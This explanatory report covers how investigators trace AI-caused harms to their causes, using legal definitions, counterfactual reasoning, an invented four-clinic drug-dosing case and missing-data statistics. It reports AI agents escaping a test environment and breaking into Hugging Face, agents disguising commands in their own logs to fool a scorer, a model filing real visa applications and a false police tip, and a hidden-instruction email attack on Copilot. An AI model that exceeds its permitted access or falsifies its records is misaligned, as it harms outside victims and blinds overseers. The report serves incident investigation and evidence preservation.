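# Tracing AI-caused harms to their causes when records are sparse and inputs uncertain

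## What tracing an AI-caused harm involves

Tracing an AI-caused harm means working back from an injury or loss to whatever led an AI system to contribute to it. For example, an investigator might trace a patient's overdose to a software change, a faulty input or careless use of the system. A hospital does this to prevent further overdoses, and a court does it to decide who should pay damages. The result is an attribution, which is a claim that a named cause produced or helped to produce the harm, with a statement of how certain the claim is.

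The cause of a harm can stay unknown long after the harm is obvious. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and many recipients lost hours even though their health had not changed. Hoffmann (2025) writes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a Georgetown University study of incident reports, that errors in how the algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for more than 19% of recipients. Although people complained throughout, neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

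### When a harm counts as an AI incident

Much later work starts from the definition of an AI incident published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines it as an event, or a series of them, in which at least one AI system "directly or indirectly" causes harm, whether because of how people built it, how they used it or how it failed. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Violations of human rights also count, as do breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. A companion page, *Name it to tame it*, reserves the term "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful.

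The word "indirectly" matters because an AI system that only gives advice cannot injure anybody unless someone acts on it. The European Union's AI Act also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" in its definition of a "serious incident", and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of indirect harm. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, and a physician relies on the reading and chooses a treatment that harms the patient. The Commission would exclude incidents that stem from wrong or unexpected use and from unexpected errors by users. That boundary looks hard to draw, since a physician who accepts a wrong reading has arguably made an error too. The guidance is still a draft. The duty to report starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines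 for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

Some legal definitions of an AI incident do not require harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. Under California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls can cause a reportable "critical safety incident" before anyone is harmed, provided the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition.

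An entry in an incident database also doesn't establish that an AI system caused the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, accepts "alleged" harms and near-harms, and requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in them. Under the OECD's reporting framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, whoever files a report must also state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, but at that early stage the answer may be little more than a guess.

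### The chain from design to harm

Most of these harms follow a similar route:

1. Developers train and design a system.
2. The system receives inputs under particular conditions of use.
3. It produces an output.
4. A person or a machine acts on the output.
5. Somebody suffers harm.

An upstream cause is an input, design choice or condition of use that acted before the harmful output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and gives an example that involves design choices. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, after which it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the flattery in combination. If so, an investigator who tested each change separately could have ruled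 out all of them.

The conditions in which an AI system is used can cause failures that look like bad design from the outside. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes the lookup fails because the order system has received too many requests, and the agent gives generic advice instead. The customer sees only a poor answer and can't tell from it whether the fault lies with the model or the missing order history.

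A person often checks an AI system's output before it leads to harm, and that check is part of the causal chain. Hoffmann describes how ETS, a testing company, used voice-recognition software to look for cheating in an English test that immigrants took for British visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS could declare a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, and they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers trusted the software too much and anchored their judgements on its results. To say how much of the harm the software caused, an investigator would need to know how the same reviewers would have judged the same recordings without the flags.

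Hoffmann requires a "direct link" between an AI system's behaviour and a harm. This sounds narrower than the OECD definition, but the two are probably closer than their wording suggests, since the visa case qualifies. In other cases, no human acts between the AI system and the harm. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable.

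People do not judge who caused a harm simply by each party's position in the causal chain. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants judged the developer to be a major cause of the harm, despite its distance from the outcome. When the story included a developer, participants also saw the human user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. Such intuitions may well sway juries and legislators, but they are poor evidence of what happened in a given case, so an investigator needs a test to establish that.

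### Counterfactuals and inverse problems

The usual test for causation uses a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if the proposed cause had been absent or different. For example, if the laboratory had sent the kidney reading in the right unit, the patient would have received a safe dose.

A but-for cause is one without which the harm would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court described the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The Court added that events often have several but-for causes. A collision may have happened only because one driver ran a red light and another failed to signal a turn, so finding one cause is no reason to stop looking for others. The European Commission's draft guidance uses the same test, counting an AI incident as a cause if the person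 would have avoided that particular harm, or probably would have, without the incident.

Whether a harm would have happened without a particular cause can depend on how we imagine that cause away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes the approach of the philosopher David Lewis, who judged a counterfactual by the imagined situation that departs least from what actually happened. On that approach, taking away an update to a clinic's medical software means leaving the old version in place, rather than imagining the clinic with no software.

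The but-for test also has a well-known problem with overdetermination, where a harm has two or more causes and each would have been sufficient alone. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) repeats a standard example in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner who would have died if only one of them had fired, so neither shot passes the test. Anglo-American courts still hold each culpable party liable in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The same entry distinguishes cause in fact, which the but-for test addresses and which is the main concern of tracing, from proximate cause, a further requirement that excludes links too remote or freakish for liability.

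An investigator cannot treat the same patient again with the cause removed, so they have to predict what would have followed. Often the best answer is a probability (for one person's harm, the probability of necessity). They make the prediction with a forward model, which calculates observable effects from assumed causes. For example, a scientist might assume a leak at a particular chimney and work out how much of the pollutant the wind will carry to a distant monitor. Inferring causes from observed effects using a forward model is called an inverse problem. The scientist faces one when they have only the monitor's readings and must identify which chimney leaked.

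Inverse problems are harder than forward problems because different causes can have the same effect. A large leak far away and a small one nearby may give identical readings at a single monitor. A second monitor in another place might distinguish them, but more careful arithmetic on the same readings will not.

Kacianka and colleagues give a household example. A cleaning robot spends an hour alone in a room with a vase, and the owner returns to find the vase broken. The robot's log records only the times at which its bumper hit something. Collisions with the walls usually come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room, or about 5 seconds apart when it turns a corner. A collision after 15 seconds therefore suggests an unexpected obstacle, most likely the vase. The expected intervals are a simple forward model, and inferring from an unusual interval that the robot broke the vase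 means solving an inverse problem. The inference could still be wrong, because the robot may have bumped into a cat, which was startled and jumped into the vase.

### Missing records, uncertain inputs and doubt about the model

The owner of the vase is ignorant in more than one way, and the different kinds of ignorance need different remedies.

Some records are missing. The robot never logged its position, which might have settled the matter. Records can also be lost in ways particular to AI systems. For each request, a language model receives a block of text that can include the operator's instructions and retrieved documents as well as the user's question. That text usually disappears after the request unless someone has arranged to keep it, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) explain in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. The company that supplies the model may also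 update or retire it without notice, leaving investigators unable to access the version that produced the harm.

An input is uncertain when the record exists but its value may be wrong or its meaning unclear. One example is a kidney reading of 1.2 with no unit. Another is a copy of a document collection made a week after the harm, since the documents may have changed in the meantime. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's incident form could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

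Doubt about the model concerns the investigator's own account of how causes lead to effects. This account is called the forward model and is separate from the AI model under investigation. Statisticians call doubt about the forward model's form structural uncertainty. If the owner never considers a cat as a possible cause, they will not correct the mistake even with a perfect log of bumper collisions.

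This doubt is severe for an investigator who cannot access the AI system, because any experiment has to run on a stand-in. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. In their example, the provider of the underlying model can inspect the training examples, and it traces the behaviour to poisoned ones with high confidence. A regulator that can only test a stand-in can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or the inputs, and it has low confidence in its conclusion.

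An investigator may be able to recover missing records from a backup, or settle the unit of a reading by calling the laboratory. Neither helps if the investigator's account leaves out the real cause. In that case, more data can even mislead, because it reduces the error due to small numbers without correcting the account, which makes a wrong answer look precise.

### The dosing case

The dosing case is invented, and all the calculations below use its data. Four clinics use an AI assistant that recommends drug doses, and each clinic has received 10,000 recommendations. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so patients with weak kidneys often need smaller doses. The assistant relies on laboratory readings of kidney function. Clinic rules require a pharmacist to check every dose.

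The overdose rate has risen at all four clinics from 2 per 1,000 recommendations. Investigators suspect two upstream causes, the vendor's update to the assistant's model and a laboratory feed that sends kidney readings in the wrong unit, which can make failing kidneys look healthy. The clinics differ in how much they were exposed to each.

| Clinic | Recommendations | Share made on the updated model | Share using the faulty feed | Observed overdoses per 1,000 recommendations |
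|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 13 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |

Clinic 1 had the update without the faulty feed, and clinic 4 had some of the faulty feed without the update. At clinic 2, each suspected cause was present for half of the recommendations, but the figures don't show whether it was the same half.

Sixty patients were injured, and logs survive for 24 of them. It is not yet known whether those 24 are typical of the 60. One of the 24 is a patient at clinic 3, where the updated model made every recommendation, most of them using the faulty feed. A pharmacist should also have checked that patient's dose, but either let it through or never saw it.

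## Setting the question and securing the records

Before looking for a cause, the four clinics need to state what happened specifically enough that the statement could be proved false. "The AI harmed our patients" is too vague to check. They could instead write that 40,000 recommendations led to 330 overdoses, when the earlier rate of 2 per 1,000 would have led to 80. That leaves 250 overdoses to explain.

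This statement would not hold if a review of the charts found that many of the 330 doses had been safe. The comparison would also be misleading if staff had started looking harder for overdoses around the time of the update. So the clinics should first define an overdose, then recount overdoses in the earlier period using the same definition.

The injured patient at clinic 3 needs a separate claim: the assistant recommended a certain dose, the patient received it, it was too high for their kidneys, and it injured them. Each part needs different records to test it, including the assistant's log, the drug chart, a repeat kidney test and the medical notes. If the chart shows that a nurse gave a different dose from the recommended one, the injury may have little to do with AI.

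### Choosing the contrast

The contrast is the specific alternative that an investigator compares with the actual events. People often leave it unstated, and two investigators with the same evidence can then disagree because they have different alternatives in mind.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model had been told to fill in a practice copy of the form and went looking for the real one when the practice copy failed to load. Compared with a test in which the practice form loaded, the broken form caused the filings. But another model might have stopped and reported the fault, and compared with that model, this one's behaviour was the cause. An engineer might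 instead point to the test set-up, which allowed the model to reach the live website. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different repairs.

In the dosing case, the choice of contrast changes the numbers. Clinic 3 had 13 overdoses per 1,000 recommendations, or 130 in all.

| Alternative for clinic 3 | Expected overdoses per 1,000 | Overdoses avoided, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model, corrected feed | 7 | 60 |
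| Old model, faulty feed left in place | 8 | 50 |
| Old model, corrected feed | 2 | 110 |
| No AI at all | Unknown | Unknown |

The 7 comes from clinic 1, which had the updated model throughout and no faulty feed. The 8 assumes that the update raises the rate by the same amount when the kidney readings are wrong. The update raised clinic 1's rate by 5, from 2 to 7, so removing it from clinic 3 should lower the rate there from 13 to 8. All of these figures also assume that the clinics' patients and staff are otherwise alike.

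The clinics don't know what the overdose rate would be with no AI at all, because the earlier rate of 2 per 1,000 comes from when doctors used the old assistant. If unaided doctors would have caused 10 overdoses per 1,000, the assistant, even with both faults, added only 3 per 1,000 at clinic 3. If they would have caused 15, patients there were safer with the faulty assistant than with none. Unaided doctors would also have read kidney results from the same laboratory, so removing the AI would not have removed the faulty feed.

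Which contrast to use depends on the decision. A vendor deciding whether to withdraw the update should compare it with the old model. A health service deciding whether to buy the assistant should compare it with having no AI. The parties to a dispute also have reasons to favour particular contrasts. If unaided doctors make many mistakes, for example, the vendor will prefer the comparison with no AI. Writing down the contrasts before anyone sees the results makes it harder to pick the most flattering one. Investigators can still add another later, as long as they record when and why.

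The wording has to be precise too. "The old model" might mean the old model with its old instructions or with the new ones, and the two could give different doses.

### Candidate causes and the records they need

The clinics already suspect the update and the laboratory feed, but they could easily have missed other possible causes. They can look for these using Ezell and colleagues' three categories (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors).

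System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to other software). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who looked only for changes to the model itself could have missed the cause.

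Contextual factors, such as the laboratory feed, vary with the situation. The task may be ambiguous, a tool may be unavailable or out of date, or the information may be wrong.

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the AI system handled the task. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind, and they divide these errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The dosing assistant might overlook the kidney reading, misinterpret it, choose a dangerous dose despite understanding it, or misplace the decimal point when writing the dose. These errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so finding one is a reason to look for the factors behind it.

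The categories overlap. For example, the reward used to train an agent is part of the system, but it also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues would put such a factor in whichever category best helps people find a remedy. That is sensible for prevention, but someone dividing up responsibility would need to avoid counting the same cause twice.

A more serious limitation for the dosing case is that the framework explains why an AI system produced a bad output but has no obvious place for the pharmacist's failure to catch it. The clinics need to add that cause themselves.

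| Candidate cause | Category | Contrast | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model update | System factor | Old model, same inputs | Model version for each recommendation, vendor's change log, working copy of the old model |
| Altered system prompt | System factor | Earlier prompt, updated model | Dated copies of the prompt |
| Kidney reading in the wrong unit | Contextual factor | Same reading in the right unit | Laboratory's own result, the message it sent, the text that reached the assistant |
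| Misuse of a correct reading | Cognitive error | Same reading, used correctly | Full input, reasoning text, recommended dose |
| Missed or skipped pharmacist's check | None | A check that followed clinic rules | Pharmacy sign-offs and their times |

Some records help identify only one kind of cause. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, change logs help with system factors, and details of a tool's version, state and errors help with contextual factors. The model's outputs and its reasoning text (the steps many models write before they answer) can help identify all three kinds of cause. However, reasoning text needs to be read with caution because it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

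Ezell and colleagues also show how little an outsider can conclude without these records. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. An outsider can tell from the public advisories that Copilot's defences failed to stop the email, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text. They would also need the change log for the defences to judge whether Microsoft's repair fixed the right fault.

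### Which records disappear first

The most informative records are often the shortest-lived. The text a model receives and the temporary computing environment an agent works in usually vanish once the task is over. The state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, changes with the next action.

In slides for a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Amazon Web Services (2026) warned that its customers lack the records specific to AI, including prompts, answers, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. These records don't exist after an incident unless the customer was already collecting them. Amazon sells cloud services, so it has some interest in customers storing more, but the warning fits what other investigators report.

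Developers also keep stored records for only a limited time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They recommend a longer initial period where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps people with financial decisions.

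Thirty days looks too short a time to keep logs. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, lists recent delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, a victim who deleted logs after 30 days would have had none left from the incident to check.

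Six months of logs would have covered all three. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to logging in August 2026, and Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) gives the federal baseline as six months of logs that staff can search immediately and a year of logs that they can retrieve. CISA also warns that a complete log can still be useless if its timestamps are unreliable or software has reduced the events to summaries. It treats anything an AI system writes about the logs as derived data, which can't replace the original entries.

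A single setting can remove both a safeguard and the evidence about it. One setting at Anthropic switched off both the safety filters on traffic from contractors and the filters' logging. Anyone who later searched the filter logs would have found nothing for that traffic, just as if nothing had gone wrong.

On the first day, then, the clinics should:

- suspend automatic deletion at the clinics, the laboratory and the vendor;
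- ask the vendor to keep the old and new models, along with their system prompts, settings and change logs;
- copy the assistant's inputs, outputs, reasoning text and calls to other software, together with any documents it consulted;
- save the network logs and the laboratory's original messages, before anyone corrects the feed;
- copy the drug charts and pharmacy sign-offs, which the assistant's vendor does not control.

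The clinics also have to stop further overdoses, and doing so can destroy evidence. Restoring the old model may overwrite the new one, and correcting the feed may remove the only example of the fault. Copying both first need not take long, but if it would delay protecting patients, the clinics should act first and record exactly what they changed and when.

### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers (the companies that put these systems on the market) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. In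 the dosing case, the vendor would be the provider and the clinics the deployers.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start in 2027 and 2028, on the same dates as the duty to report serious incidents. A dosing assistant that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

Even then, a compliant log might not be enough to trace a harm. Article 12 requires the log to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it specifies the log's contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. A vendor could arguably comply with a log that gives the time and dose of each recommendation but omits the kidney reading.

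After a serious incident, Article 73 of the Act forbids the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that might affect later findings about the cause, unless it has told the authorities first.

### Joining two sets of records: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held records that the other lacked, and for several days neither realised they were investigating the same event.

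Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events from an intrusion and attributes them to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company knew what the agents had done, but it could not tell which model powered them, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller timeline from Hugging Face. It covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the agent had left on an external code-execution service, so a large part of the evidence came from outside the victim's own machines.

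Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and says the analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days. Other organisations would benefit from choosing and testing a model they can run themselves before they need it.

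OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the logs of its own servers, but it did not connect them with the break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes how it made the connection:

1. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Staff traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, and saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face.
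2. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that they had preserved from an account on another company's storage service.
3. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the break-in.
4. Hugging Face added that the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account had turned up in its investigation.

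The credentials alone would have left some doubt, because some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used came from the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. It is very hard to believe that the server name and the storage account also matched by coincidence. The match was possible because both companies had kept exact identifiers, which a summary of the attack might well have left out. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the last of the recovered actions.

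OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents on an improvised message board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials, which was good practice for preserving evidence. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

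The records existed in each case, so better logging alone would not have been enough. Different people saw different pieces, and nobody had asked the question that would have connected those pieces. But the signals are easier to pick out now than they would have been among the ordinary alerts of a large company.

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour also depends on which conditions are compared. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Compared with solvable tasks, apparently impossible ones look like an important cause. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products. By that comparison, the stripped-down test conditions were a cause.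 Both may be right, and a reader who saw only one of the figures would have only part of the explanation.

### What independent reviewers could see

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the limits of what the researchers saw.

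The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signals in May and the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope. The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the model that had done most of the work because OpenAI had made it inaccessible. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions.

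At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor guide to how agents usually behaved because it leaves out most of those that did nothing suspicious. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. To check how complete this collection was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

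Some of the records were false. The agents had experimented with disguising their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that differed from the ones the agent had run. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them.

Because there was too much text for three people to read, they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR reports that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. I find it hard to see what else they could have done in six days, but

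 it does mean that the kinder interpretations of the agents' conduct deserve some suspicion.

The reasoning text still gave evidence about the agents' motives that a log of actions could not. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two motives would have looked much the same from the victim's side.

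### Proposals for preserving evidence

The outside review happened because OpenAI chose to allow it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that this arrangement is too fragile. California officials said the intrusion fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends laws that specify which data developers of the most advanced models must preserve and that require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, which might have spared Hugging Face several days of uncertainty.

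On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask developers to preserve the model and its training, testing and deployment environments as far as an investigation needs them, and to confirm that logging works before restarting an agent. Hoefer notes that the practices include keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and analysing the root cause.

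The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. They exclude events in which an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions. A developer may therefore have to trace the cause before it knows whether the practices apply, so it is safer to preserve the evidence either way.

The guidance also offers little to victims, as the TechRadar piece complains. The piece advises organisations to keep their own logs where agents cannot reach them, and to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim to check. The same advice would suit the clinics, whose pharmacy and laboratory records do not depend on the assistant or its vendor.

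Companies may resist keeping and sharing so much information. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes piloting "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and frank reporting. Lawmakers would have to decide how far that protection should go, because an injured person may need the same records to show what caused their injury.

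## Rebuilding the sequence of events from partial records

Once the clinics have copied the surviving records, they can put events in order. For the injured patient at clinic 3, the sequence runs from a blood test to an overdose, and at least one step left no record. A timeline that lists only the recorded steps would look complete despite the missing one. The clinics should instead list every step that ought to have happened and mark each one as recorded, inferred or missing.

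A recorded entry rests on an original record from the time. An inferred entry has no record of its own, but other records imply it, and the timeline states the reasoning. An entry is missing if the step should have left a record, nobody can find one, and the other records don't settle what happened. The patient's timeline might look like this:

| Step | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory measures kidney function | Recorded | Laboratory's own result |
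| Assistant receives the reading | Recorded | Input in the assistant's log |
| Updated model processes it | Inferred | Clinic 3 used the updated model for every recommendation |
| Assistant recommends a dose | Recorded | Output in the assistant's log |
| Pharmacist checks the dose | Missing | No sign-off found |
| Nurse gives the dose | Recorded | Drug chart |
| Dose injures the patient | Inferred | Repeat kidney test and medical notes |

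The last entry will always be an inference, because no instrument records one event causing another.

The pharmacist may have skipped the check, or the sign-off may have disappeared later. To find out which, the clinics can look for the pharmacy's other sign-offs from the same hour. If those survive, the system was working and the pharmacist more likely skipped the check, so the clinics can change the entry from missing to inferred. If the whole hour is blank, the gap isn't evidence for either explanation.

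Recorded entries also vary in strength as evidence, so investigators should grade each one in the timeline. The strongest are automatic entries in a system that the AI could not alter, such as the laboratory's own result. A log that the AI could write to is weaker, as the disguised commands in the OpenAI transcripts showed. Later summaries are weaker still, because their authors chose what to leave out.

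Recorded times need to be checked separately from the order of events. If two systems' clocks disagree, the assistant may seem to have received a reading before the laboratory sent it. The clinics can measure the difference by comparing the times both systems logged for the same message. When a step has no recorded time, the steps before and after it limit when it could have happened. For example, if a pharmacist made a check, it should have come after the recommendation and before the dose.

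### Checking one source against another

Agreement between two records is informative only if they could have disagreed. If the kidney reading on the drug chart was copied from the assistant's screen, it will match the assistant's log even when both are wrong. The laboratory's own result predates the faulty feed, so comparing it with the assistant's input can expose the error.

An outside source may also know what happened after the AI's own record ends. Anthropic's transcript of the false tip to the Philadelphia police could show that the model had submitted the form, but not what the police did with it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the department says the tip was marked as spam and never reached its Real-Time Crime Center.

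Sources can seem to conflict when they have counted different things. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a hacking test 122 times in 2026 and found that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure as 9 runs out of 43 because it counts only runs of Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, while UK AISI counted runs of several models. Subtraction attributes the remaining run to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that UK AISI names, and a timeline should mark that attribution as an inference.

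### How records go missing

The clinics have logs for 24 of the 60 injured patients. What they can learn about the other 36 depends on why those patients' logs are missing.

If logs disappear by chance, for example when a failing disk destroys files regardless of their contents, the surviving logs are a random sample. The share of them that show the wrong unit is then a fair estimate of the share among all 60 patients.

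Logs may instead disappear at different rates in different groups, but by chance within each group. For example, clinic 3 may keep its logs longer than the others. Statisticians call such records "missing at random", a confusing name because the loss is random only after allowing for a known factor, here the clinic. Investigators can still make a fair estimate by calculating the share for each group and weighting it by the group's size.

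For example, suppose clinic 3 had 20 of the injured patients and kept 12 of their logs, of which 10 show the wrong unit. The other clinics had 40 patients and also kept 12 logs, of which 5 show the wrong unit. Pooling the logs gives 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. But clinic 3 has half of the logs and only a third of the patients. Weighting each group by its number of patients gives about 33 out of 60, or 56%.

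The hardest case is when logs disappear because of what they contain. For example, an assistant might crash whenever a reading arrives in an unexpected unit, and lose the log of that session. The surviving logs would then understate the problem, no matter how many there were. Investigators can also introduce bias by how they select records, as OpenAI did when it picked METR's first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the contents of records affect which ones survive, investigators can calculate the most extreme results the missing records would allow, assume a rule for how records were lost and defend it, or look for the same facts in other sources.

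The clinics can't tell from the surviving logs alone which of these happened. They can compare patients with and without logs on facts known for all 60, such as the clinic, the date and the drug. A large difference would be evidence that the logs aren't missing purely by chance. But the two groups could match on all these facts and still differ in the unit of the kidney reading, which is what the clinics want to know.

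Finding out how the logs were lost helps more. A schedule that deletes logs by date removes them regardless of their units. But if the fault began on a particular day, the schedule could still remove a larger share of the faulty readings than of the others, so the clinics would need to account for the date.

### How many patients had the wrong unit

Fifteen of the 24 surviving logs show the wrong unit. The total would be 15 out of 60 patients (25%) if none of the 36 lost logs showed it, and 51 out of 60 (85%) if all of them did. As long as the surviving logs are accurate, the true share lies between these bounds, regardless of why the other logs were lost. The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of the logs are lost.

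The clinics can be more precise if they assume that the logs are missing at random and that no known factor needs allowing for. The best estimate is then 15 out of 24, or 62.5%. Chance could easily have made this figure too high or too low, because 24 is a small number. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

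where p is 0.625, n is 24 and z is 1.96. This works out at (0.705 ± 0.210) / 1.160, or about 43% to 79%. The formula treats the 24 patients as a sample from a much larger group, so it somewhat overstates the uncertainty about these particular 60.

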